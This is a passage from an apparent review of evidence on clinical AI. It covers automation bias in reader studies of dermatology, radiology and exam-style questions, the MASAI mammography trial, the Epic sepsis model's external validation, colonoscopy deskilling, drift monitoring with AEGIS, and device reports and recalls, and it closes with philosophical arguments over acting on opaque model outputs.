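The rates looked very different once Chanda and colleagues separated the cases by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

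| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), compared with two of 25 without apparent support. When CORA was right and a passage seemed to support its answer, they switched 77% of the time. The difference between 65% and 77% could be due to chance, since the lower figure comes from only 23 cases, so there is little evidence that physicians could still tell good advice from bad when a passage seemed to support it.

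No passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug but lack the fact that settles the question. Checking a source is one way to test an answer independently, but it works only if the reader notices that the fact is missing.

Deferring to a supported answer was still a sensible policy on average. In the 144 disagreements with apparent support in which one side was right, CORA was right 121 times. In the 75 such disagreements without apparent support, CORA was right 50 times, but the physicians mostly kept their own answers and ended up with 40 right. By not switching, they avoided 23 errors and left 33 uncorrected.

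These figures do not show that the passages caused physicians to change their minds. The physicians rated the passages after learning CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have rated them more favorably. The study did not test a version of CORA without citations. The self-reliance rate for supported answers is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with good evidence, irrelevant evidence or no evidence.

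### Lay people and primary care doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), is a separate project from the exam-question audit by Xu, Gao and colleagues. It compared four kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses. The participants were 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors, and the team randomly assigned each to one kind:

- the model's prediction and its confidence, with no further explanation
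- a Grad-CAM heat map
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images

A separate image model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V was used to write a justification for each one, right or wrong. These justifications therefore could not show what had determined the prediction, but participants had no way of knowing this.

Half the participants diagnosed each case before receiving the advice. The others had the advice from the start and later reconsidered without it. Everyone reviewed 12 photographs.

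The lay participants had to tell melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The team chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two, close to its normal accuracy. With the model's advice, participants' overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on moles and by half a point on melanomas. The change on melanomas is indistinguishable from no change, so the advice mainly kept people from mistaking harmless moles for cancer.

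| Explanation | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The ordering is the same in every column, but most of the differences between explanations are not statistically significant. Compared with the prediction alone, neither the text's advantage when the AI was right (p = 0.18) nor its extra harm when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11) reached significance. The total swing between right and wrong advice did differ significantly, at 34.5 points with the text and 23.2 with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The data therefore support the claim that the text made people depend more on the AI, but not that it made them more accurate overall than another kind of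 explanation would have.

When the AI was right but dermatologists rated its explanation as poor, the text also helped significantly more than heat maps or similar images. This is consistent with people responding more to how convincing the text sounded than to what it said about the photograph.

The primary care doctors had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for a photograph. On their own, they put the right condition first 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the AI's mistakes.

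That conclusion is weaker than it appears because the doctors would have got few of these cases right without the advice. They received wrong advice about 2.5 times each, or roughly 380 times in all. At their unaided accuracy of 11.5%, they would have got about 44 of those cases right, or 11 for each kind of explanation. Even if the doctors had always followed the wrong advice, their average accuracy on those cases could have fallen by only about 11 percentage points.

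The doctors improved most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with the language model's text (17.7 points). The difference is not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the text to four points better. The text may have helped them in another way, since their confidence matched their accuracy better with the text than without AI.

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for lay people who read the text. Both figures match the preprint, so the main lay result seems not to have changed in peer review. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT, reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction.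 The preprint had the same ranking, but there it could have been due to chance.

### Explanation formats in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), found a benefit from longer explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI images and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

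| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly above zero. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who received little or no explanation.

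Part of the gain may simply reflect better answers from GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis and 13 for the list. The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but disappeared when the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The team reasonably objects that this removes the cases where the advice mattered most, but those are also the cases in which the groups received advice of different quality.

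The result on wrong advice also depends on very few cases, since GPT-4 made only four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning. Each group had only about 25 radiologists. One easily spotted error could noticeably change the 30% figure. The radiologists gave only one answer per case, so those who matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake on their own.

### Task, expertise or format

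The studies appear to contradict one another. Bad advice misled very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study but not primary care doctors in Xu's. Written explanations made lay people more dependent on AI advice, while step-by-step reasoning seemed to help radiologists.

Differences in the task explain much of the first contradiction. The primary care doctors rarely knew the answer, so wrong advice could rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They could also list the AI's diagnosis second or third without giving up their own. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had to choose one category on a scale, so when an image was borderline, a suggestion could easily move them to the next category.

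Expertise seems to protect people from deferring too readily to AI advice. The best evidence comes from comparing groups on the same task, such as Dratsch's inexperienced and very experienced radiologists, whose results differed. Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the doctors, and the share classed as deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students.

But that measure is unreliable. It counts participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, which includes people who would have missed the other cases anyway. If primary care doctors were right 11.5% of the time regardless of the advice, about three quarters of them would count as deferential by chance. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before receiving advice. Less accurate people are more likely to miss the cases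 the AI got wrong, even without its advice, so the definition would produce some of that link even if nobody deferred.

The evidence on format is the hardest to interpret, because no study compared all these formats on the same people and tasks. A list of five diagnoses may mislead because it looks complete, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest, and a guideline passage may mislead because it looks like proof. GPT-4V had to write text supporting a diagnosis from another model, while GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning with its own diagnosis. This difference may have made GPT-4's reasoning more useful, though neither experiment tested that.

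Other research is more favorable to explanations, partly because it often measures different outcomes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), from Chanda's group, found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. Neither is useful by itself if it rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones. The group's later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), also reported better diagnostic accuracy.

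The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety; two of them found an improvement and two found harm. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging and found none that tested whether explanations influenced clinical decisions.

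### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, because they may then notice a disagreement with the AI more easily. Xu and colleagues recommend this and call their results "clear evidence" for it.

By the end of the second round, accuracy did not differ significantly by whether the advice came first, for lay people or for doctors. The share of deferential lay participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, but the increase was not significant for any of the four explanations. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who read the language model's text. It is uncertain how much of that increase was deference, because the measure also includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

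Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research with contrary findings, in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a first hypothesis but did little good afterwards. Early advice may bring up a disease the doctor would not have considered. Once she has settled on an answer, she may have stopped looking for others.

The physicians in Chanda's study all answered before seeing CORA's advice. They then corrected 110 of their wrong answers, so advice can help even when it comes late. But they also gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Answering first therefore does not reliably stop physicians from abandoning a correct answer, though it does leave a record that someone else can use of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

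Warning clinicians that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to keep those mistakes from affecting their judgment. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became less accurate when a language model gave them flawed suggestions, even though they had received training in AI.

### Combining independent judgements

With independent opinions on record, a hospital could combine them by a rule instead of asking one doctor to weigh the AI's advice. Suppose two doctors and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question. Each doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right if both doctors are right, or if one doctor and the AI are:

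0.75² + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.88

The majority vote of the two doctors and the AI is right 88% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. If both doctors learn the AI's answer first and adopt it, all three votes are the same and accuracy falls to 85%. The gain also shrinks if the doctors and the AI find the same cases difficult, as they often will.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a computer to combine diagnoses that doctors and several language models had made separately for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. Since the doctors and models didn't work together, the study shows how accurate their combined diagnoses can be, but not how a hospital team would behave.

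An experiment with radiologists suggests why a fixed rule might work better than letting doctors decide how much weight to give AI advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and treated them as new information even when they reflected evidence the radiologists had already used. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to assign a case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

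That would save work but remove the second opinion in the cases assigned to the AI. A less drastic rule would send a case to another doctor only when the first doctor and the AI disagree. In Chanda's study, one was right and the other wrong in 219 of 736 decisions, so at least about 30% of cases would have needed another opinion. The rule would have missed the cases in which both chose the same wrong answer. None of these experiments tested the rule on patients, and its value would depend on how well the extra doctor did on the cases where the first doctor and the AI disagreed.

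### Selected cases and unrealistic error rates

The average benefit in a reader study depends on how often its designers let the AI be wrong. If a is the share of cases on which the AI is right, the lay participants who read GPT-4V's texts changed in accuracy by

13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) percentage points

With ten right answers out of 12, this gives the 7.7-point gain in the experiment. An AI that was right 95% of the time would give a gain of about 11.7 points, and one that was right less than 61% of the time would do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that people would treat advice the same way whatever the AI's error rate, which is probably wrong because people tend to check a system less closely when it seldom fails. A study in which 30% of the suggestions are wrong, such as Dratsch's, may therefore overstate how many errors a good system would cause and understate how likely people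 would be to accept each wrong suggestion.

Selected cases can also make a model look better than it is. The doctors in Xu's study received advice that was right about 79% of the time, because the team picked images to reach that figure. On the team's full test set, the model used for the doctors' task had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each disease) of only 48% for the four main conditions. The doctors' large gain therefore doesn't show how much the model would help in a clinic. CORA's test was also easier, because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which its search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set.

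The cases leave out much of what a clinician would use. Xu's doctors had a photograph but could not examine the patient or see a medical history. More information might have helped them reject wrong advice, while time pressure might have made them accept more of it. Wrong answers had no consequences, and the scoring treated missing a melanoma the same as mistaking a mole for one. Spitzer and colleagues also measured whether diagnoses were right, not how much harm the wrong ones would have done.

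Each participant handled between nine and 50 cases, usually in one sitting. Chanda's physicians never learned which of CORA's answers had been wrong. A clinician who uses one system for a year might learn where it tends to fail, or might stop forming an opinion of her own and lose some of the skill needed to catch its mistakes. An experiment that lasts half an hour can't show which is more likely.

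## Trials and records of systems in clinical use

To find out whether a system leaves patients better off, researchers need trials that follow patients over time or records from hospitals that already use it. Reader studies aren't enough because they end with a diagnosis. Neither trials nor records require an explanation of the model, because researchers use them to measure what happens to patients.

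### Breast screening in Sweden

The best case for relying on a track record comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* calls it the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram.

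The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's findings to help them. The trial tested this way of dividing up the work, so its results don't show how well Transpara would perform without radiologists.

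Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

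| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group also needed 44% fewer readings, which implies that about 88% of its examinations had one reader instead of two.

The interval cancer rates correspond to 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction,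 since the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, gives a 16% reduction for invasive interval cancers, but that figure comes from even fewer cases.

The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. AI support found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 came to light afterwards, as interval cancers. The two numbers would be about equal if all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, so many would probably have surfaced later or never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. That is plausible, but results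 from later screening rounds would be better evidence. The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret for the same reason. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer also raises it.

MASAI still gives a radiologist a good reason to rely on a risk score that nobody can explain, if she uses it as the trial's radiologists did. The trial would have counted the missed cancers even if the software relied on a shortcut, though a shortcut that worked in Sweden might fail elsewhere. Hall identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. Recruitment ended in 2022 and the interval cancer results came out in 2026, so a hospital that buys a newer version is relying partly on the record of an older one. Karin Dembrower, a breast radiologist who led an evaluation of a competing product, told Karolinska Institutet (2026)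 that all algorithms do very well in their manufacturers' own studies, and that hospitals need an independent evaluation of an algorithm where they intend to use it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model without such an evaluation. The proprietary model, which warns of sepsis, came with Epic's patient-record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* that Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83.

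At the alert threshold that the researchers used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so 1,000 stays would look roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About 13% of the alerts were correct. Clinicians had missed sepsis in only about five of the 23 patients, so many of the correct alerts gave them no new information.

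According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and it could not have changed the AUC.

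Epic and Wong's team also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Wong's team also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model's AUC was 0.62 when they used all its scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about chance when they used only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting an infection, such as ordering a blood culture. This suggests that much of what the model detected was the doctors' own suspicion.

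Epic revised the model in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The figures above describe the earlier version and don't show how well the current one performs.

Wong's team found the problem from hospital records, without Epic's formula. The study can't show whether the alerts saved or harmed anyone, because it had no comparable group of patients treated without the model.

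### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Even an accurate system could do harm if clinicians become less able to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of this. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Randomised trials have found that this helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, ranks colonoscopy and breast screening as the tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit.

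Budzyń's team compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop of six percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

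Other explanations remain, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the workload rose sharply. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the patients they examined with AI, below their earlier rate without it. If AI helped at all, something else lowered detection in that group, possibly lost skill, heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

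Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they might lose a habit of attention that quickly. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it. The answer matters for any system whose errors clinicians are supposed to catch, because clinicians who had become worse at the task would find automation bias harder to resist.

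### How performance drifts

A system can also become less accurate after a good trial. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* quotes Lawrence Tallon, head of the UK's medicines regulator, as saying of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift". Most medical AI does not learn in use, because manufacturers lock it after approval and any improvement requires retraining and new validation, Farhad Abtahi of Karolinska Institutet told Newsbeast. But a locked model can still drift because the hospital around it changes.

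*RAISE* (2023), a proposal for overseeing AI in radiology, lists three kinds of change. A hospital may buy new scanners or alter their settings, a disease may start to look different, or doctors may revise their diagnostic standards. If the standards change, the same test results can lead to a different diagnosis from one year to the next, and a model trained on the old standard will be wrong more often.

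Hospitals can watch for drift without understanding the model. They can compare incoming data with earlier data, which is quick but indirect, since new scanners may change the data without affecting accuracy. They can also compare the model's outputs with the eventual diagnoses. This measures accuracy directly, but hospitals have to wait for the diagnoses, which the model may have influenced. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the record may show a false alarm.

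### AEGIS, a set of rules for monitoring

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026) turns both kinds of comparison into fixed rules for models that developers retrain as new patients arrive. In each cycle, software tests the retrained model on a fixed set of patients that no version has trained on, and tests the model already in use on the newest patients.

To measure change in the data, AEGIS compares old and new patients on each of 34 measurements, such as heart rate. For every possible value, it calculates the share of patients at or below that value in each group, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares:

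D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

A measurement counts as shifted if its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is too large to attribute to chance after a Bonferroni correction for 34 tests. The drift score is the proportion of measurements that shifted.

The researchers tried the rules on a model that identifies sepsis in intensive care records. The software goes through these steps in order and stops at the first that applies:

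1. **Reject** the new model if its sensitivity on the fixed patients is below 0.65.
2. Send it for **clinical review** if its sensitivity is below 0.66 or its specificity below 0.60, or if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
3. Give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or if scores for fairness or explainability are too low.
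4. Otherwise, **approve** it.

A separate alarm for the model already in use goes off if the model's sensitivity on the newest patients is below 0.65, if that sensitivity has fallen by more than 0.02 to 0.03 from its result on the fixed set of patients, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

The authors call all these thresholds illustrative. As written, they leave a gap, because a drift score of 0.80 is, on its own, too high for conditional approval and too low for an alarm.

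Afdideh and colleagues then ran 11 cycles, designing the later ones to produce each decision.

| Cycle | Newest patients | Sensitivity of new model | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.81 | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 with grossly distorted values | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
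| 9 | Same hospital | 0.82 | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 with corrupted values and diagnoses | 0.43 | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

In cycle 10, the new model would have missed more than half the cases of sepsis, but its AUC had fallen only from 0.922 to 0.912, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have seen little sign of the problem.

AEGIS's approval of the new model in cycle 8 is harder to defend, because the model's sensitivity was slightly lower than that of the model sent for review in cycle 7 and 0.026 below that of the first approved model. According to the paper, the full system defers the comparison with the first model in this case, and a simpler version without the alarm would have sent the new model for review. The alarm about the old model therefore relaxed a check on its replacement. That may be right if the old model is dangerous enough, but it seems a person should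 make that decision.

A more realistic test used unaltered data from two hospitals. The drift score never raised a false alarm when both batches came from the same hospital. When they came from different hospitals, detection depended heavily on the number of patients.

| Patients in batch | Average drift score, other hospital | Batches above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
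| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

The hospitals differed by the same amount in every row, but the score rose because a statistical test can detect smaller differences in larger batches. The score therefore reflects the strength of the evidence that something changed more than the size of the change, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be wrong for a larger one.

Checking accuracy requires even more patients. About 9% of the patients in the first training set had sepsis, so a batch of 500 would include about 44 cases. If the model's true sensitivity were 72%, the measured figure could easily fall between 59% and 85%. Alarms triggered by a drop of two or three points would therefore mostly be due to chance. The paper recommends confidence intervals for small samples, which would reduce false alarms but delay true ones.

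In a second test, on a model that outlines brain tumours, AEGIS rejected any new version that scored below the last approved one, including the last five versions. The paper reports that a tolerance slightly above 0.019 would have let all five through, because each approved version becomes the reference for the next. The score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698 in steps that were each within the tolerance. Also comparing every version with a fixed reference, as the sepsis rules do, guards against this gradual decline.

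AEGIS has not yet run in a working hospital, and its drift score can't detect a change in diagnostic standards that doesn't alter the measurements. Its developers did not measure how much staff time it would take, and that time could be the main obstacle. Inova Health, a hospital group in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds a dozen or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reports that Brian Anderson, who heads an industry coalition building a shared registry, said in 2025 that hospitals had nowhere to compare results with one another.

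### Incident reports and recalls

Regulators rely largely on people reporting harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of such reports for AI devices in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. Afdideh and colleagues give the count as 943 reports on 823 devices between 2010 and 2023, an average of little more than one per device.

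This doesn't show that the devices are safe, because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event and nobody has to report it. A single missed diagnosis is also hard to recognise as a device failure. In Wong's study, the Epic model failed to flag well over 1,500 patients with sepsis. Clinicians recognised sepsis in many of them anyway. For the rest, the record would show that the patient got worse, but not that the software should have raised an alarm.

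In Europe, it can be hard to find out which devices contain AI. Newsbeast describes a 2026 study that identified 386 AI products in the EU's device database. The researchers could identify only 28 of them as AI from the database entries and had to use other sources for the rest.

In 2025, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no published clinical testing. A recall means that someone found a fault, but not necessarily that a patient was harmed, and the remedy is often a software fix rather than removal from the market.

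There are also reports of injury, but they rarely establish the cause. In February 2026, Reuters investigated TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards, including reports of injuries to at least ten patients. The reports are unconfirmed. They may have increased because the AI misdirected surgeons, because more surgeons used the system, or because publicity and lawsuits prompted more reports. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can calculate whether the rate of injury rose.

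### Failures that an average can hide

Random assignment made the two groups of women in MASAI alike, so differences in their results can be attributed to AI-supported reading. Records from ordinary practice are less reliable evidence of an AI's effect. In a large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. They may have chosen differently for easy and difficult mammograms, and researchers can adjust only for differences that someone recorded. However, records from practice cover far more patients than most trials, including kinds of patients that trials leave out, and can cover software versions released after a trial has ended.

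The number of patients matters most for small groups. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to epocrates, but the trial provides little evidence about rarer characteristics. Suppose that 5% of the cancers in each arm occurred in one such group, and that AI-supported screening found only half of them. Overall sensitivity would still be 80.5% if sensitivity among all other women were just 82.1%. The AI arm had about 420 cancers, so 21 would be in this group, and screening would have found 10 or 11 of them. Double reading would have found about 13 of the 18 in its arm. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the trial might not reveal that the software was failing these women.

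In the brain tumour test in AEGIS, the fixed test patients had all been treated, but the researchers later trained the model on scans from before surgery. They scored the model on how closely it agreed with experts' outlines, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the seventh and eleventh cycles, its score rose from 0.89 to 0.93 on new scans but fell from 0.74 to 0.71 on the treated patients. In a hospital with equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the average would have stayed at 0.82 despite that fall.

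The researchers noticed the decline because they tested the treated patients separately. A screening programme could do the same for a rare group of women once it had recorded several hundred cancers among them, but only if its records showed which women belonged to the group and which software version read each mammogram.

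## Arguments over acting on outputs no one can explain

A trial such as MASAI measures how patients fare when doctors use a system, but it doesn't explain the system's outputs. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether good results alone justify acting on an output that nobody can explain, and about whether a researcher can call such an output a discovery.

### The comparison with drugs

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that good results can be enough. His argument has three premises:

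1. Doctors are right to use some treatments that nobody can explain.
2. Tests on patients justify these treatments, whether or not anyone has a theory of how they work.
3. An opaque model resembles these treatments in the ways that matter.

If all three are true, a clinician may use a model for any task where tests have shown it to be accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's view that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy.

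Doctors have long used treatments that no one could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (Prince and Savulescu, 2025) discusses the objection that a doctor who can't explain an MRI scanner can at least find an engineer who can, while nobody can explain a black box model. This distinguishes black box models from scanners but not from lithium, since no expert can fully explain how lithium works either.

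London supports the second premise with treatments that were based on a theory but failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene supplements early because the people taking them had more lung cancer and more deaths. These cases show that acting on an untested theory is dangerous, but they don't show that theories are useless once treatments are tested. Doctors who know that aspirin stops platelets from clumping can predict that it will be riskier alongside another drug that impairs clotting, even if no trial has combined the two.

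The third premise is the weakest. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Manufacturers lock most medical models so that they don't change, but a locked model can still go wrong when the world does. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that treats doubtful scans from an area with a toxic factory as serious cancer. Suppose 80 of every 100 such scans show a serious cancer while the factory is running, and only 20 do after it closes. The model's false diagnoses then rise from 20 to 80 per 100, although the software is the same.

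Antibiotics also stop working as bacteria become resistant, but doctors know what an antibiotic is supposed to kill, so they can grow a patient's bacteria in a laboratory and test the drug on them. But if nobody knew that the model was using the patient's address, nobody would think to recheck the factory. A hospital might still notice the problem by comparing diagnoses with outcomes, unless treatment hides the outcome. When surgeons remove a tumour that would never have caused harm, the patient does well and the operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

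Drug trials measure whether patients get better, while most tests of AI models measure accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to better health, because its benefit depends on how clinicians respond to it. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of 100 cancers but doctors act on only 60% of its correct alarms, while an interpretable one detects 80 and doctors act on 80%. The opaque model leads to treatment for 54 patients and the interpretable one for 64. A trial could test whether doctors really behave this way.

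London's own conditions address much of this objection. He would restrict each model to the decisions it has been validated for, test it against standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and keep checking it afterwards. Under those conditions, the comparison with drugs supports using Transpara as the MASAI radiologists did, but not using a model whose only evidence is a high AUC on old records.

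### Whether reliability justifies belief

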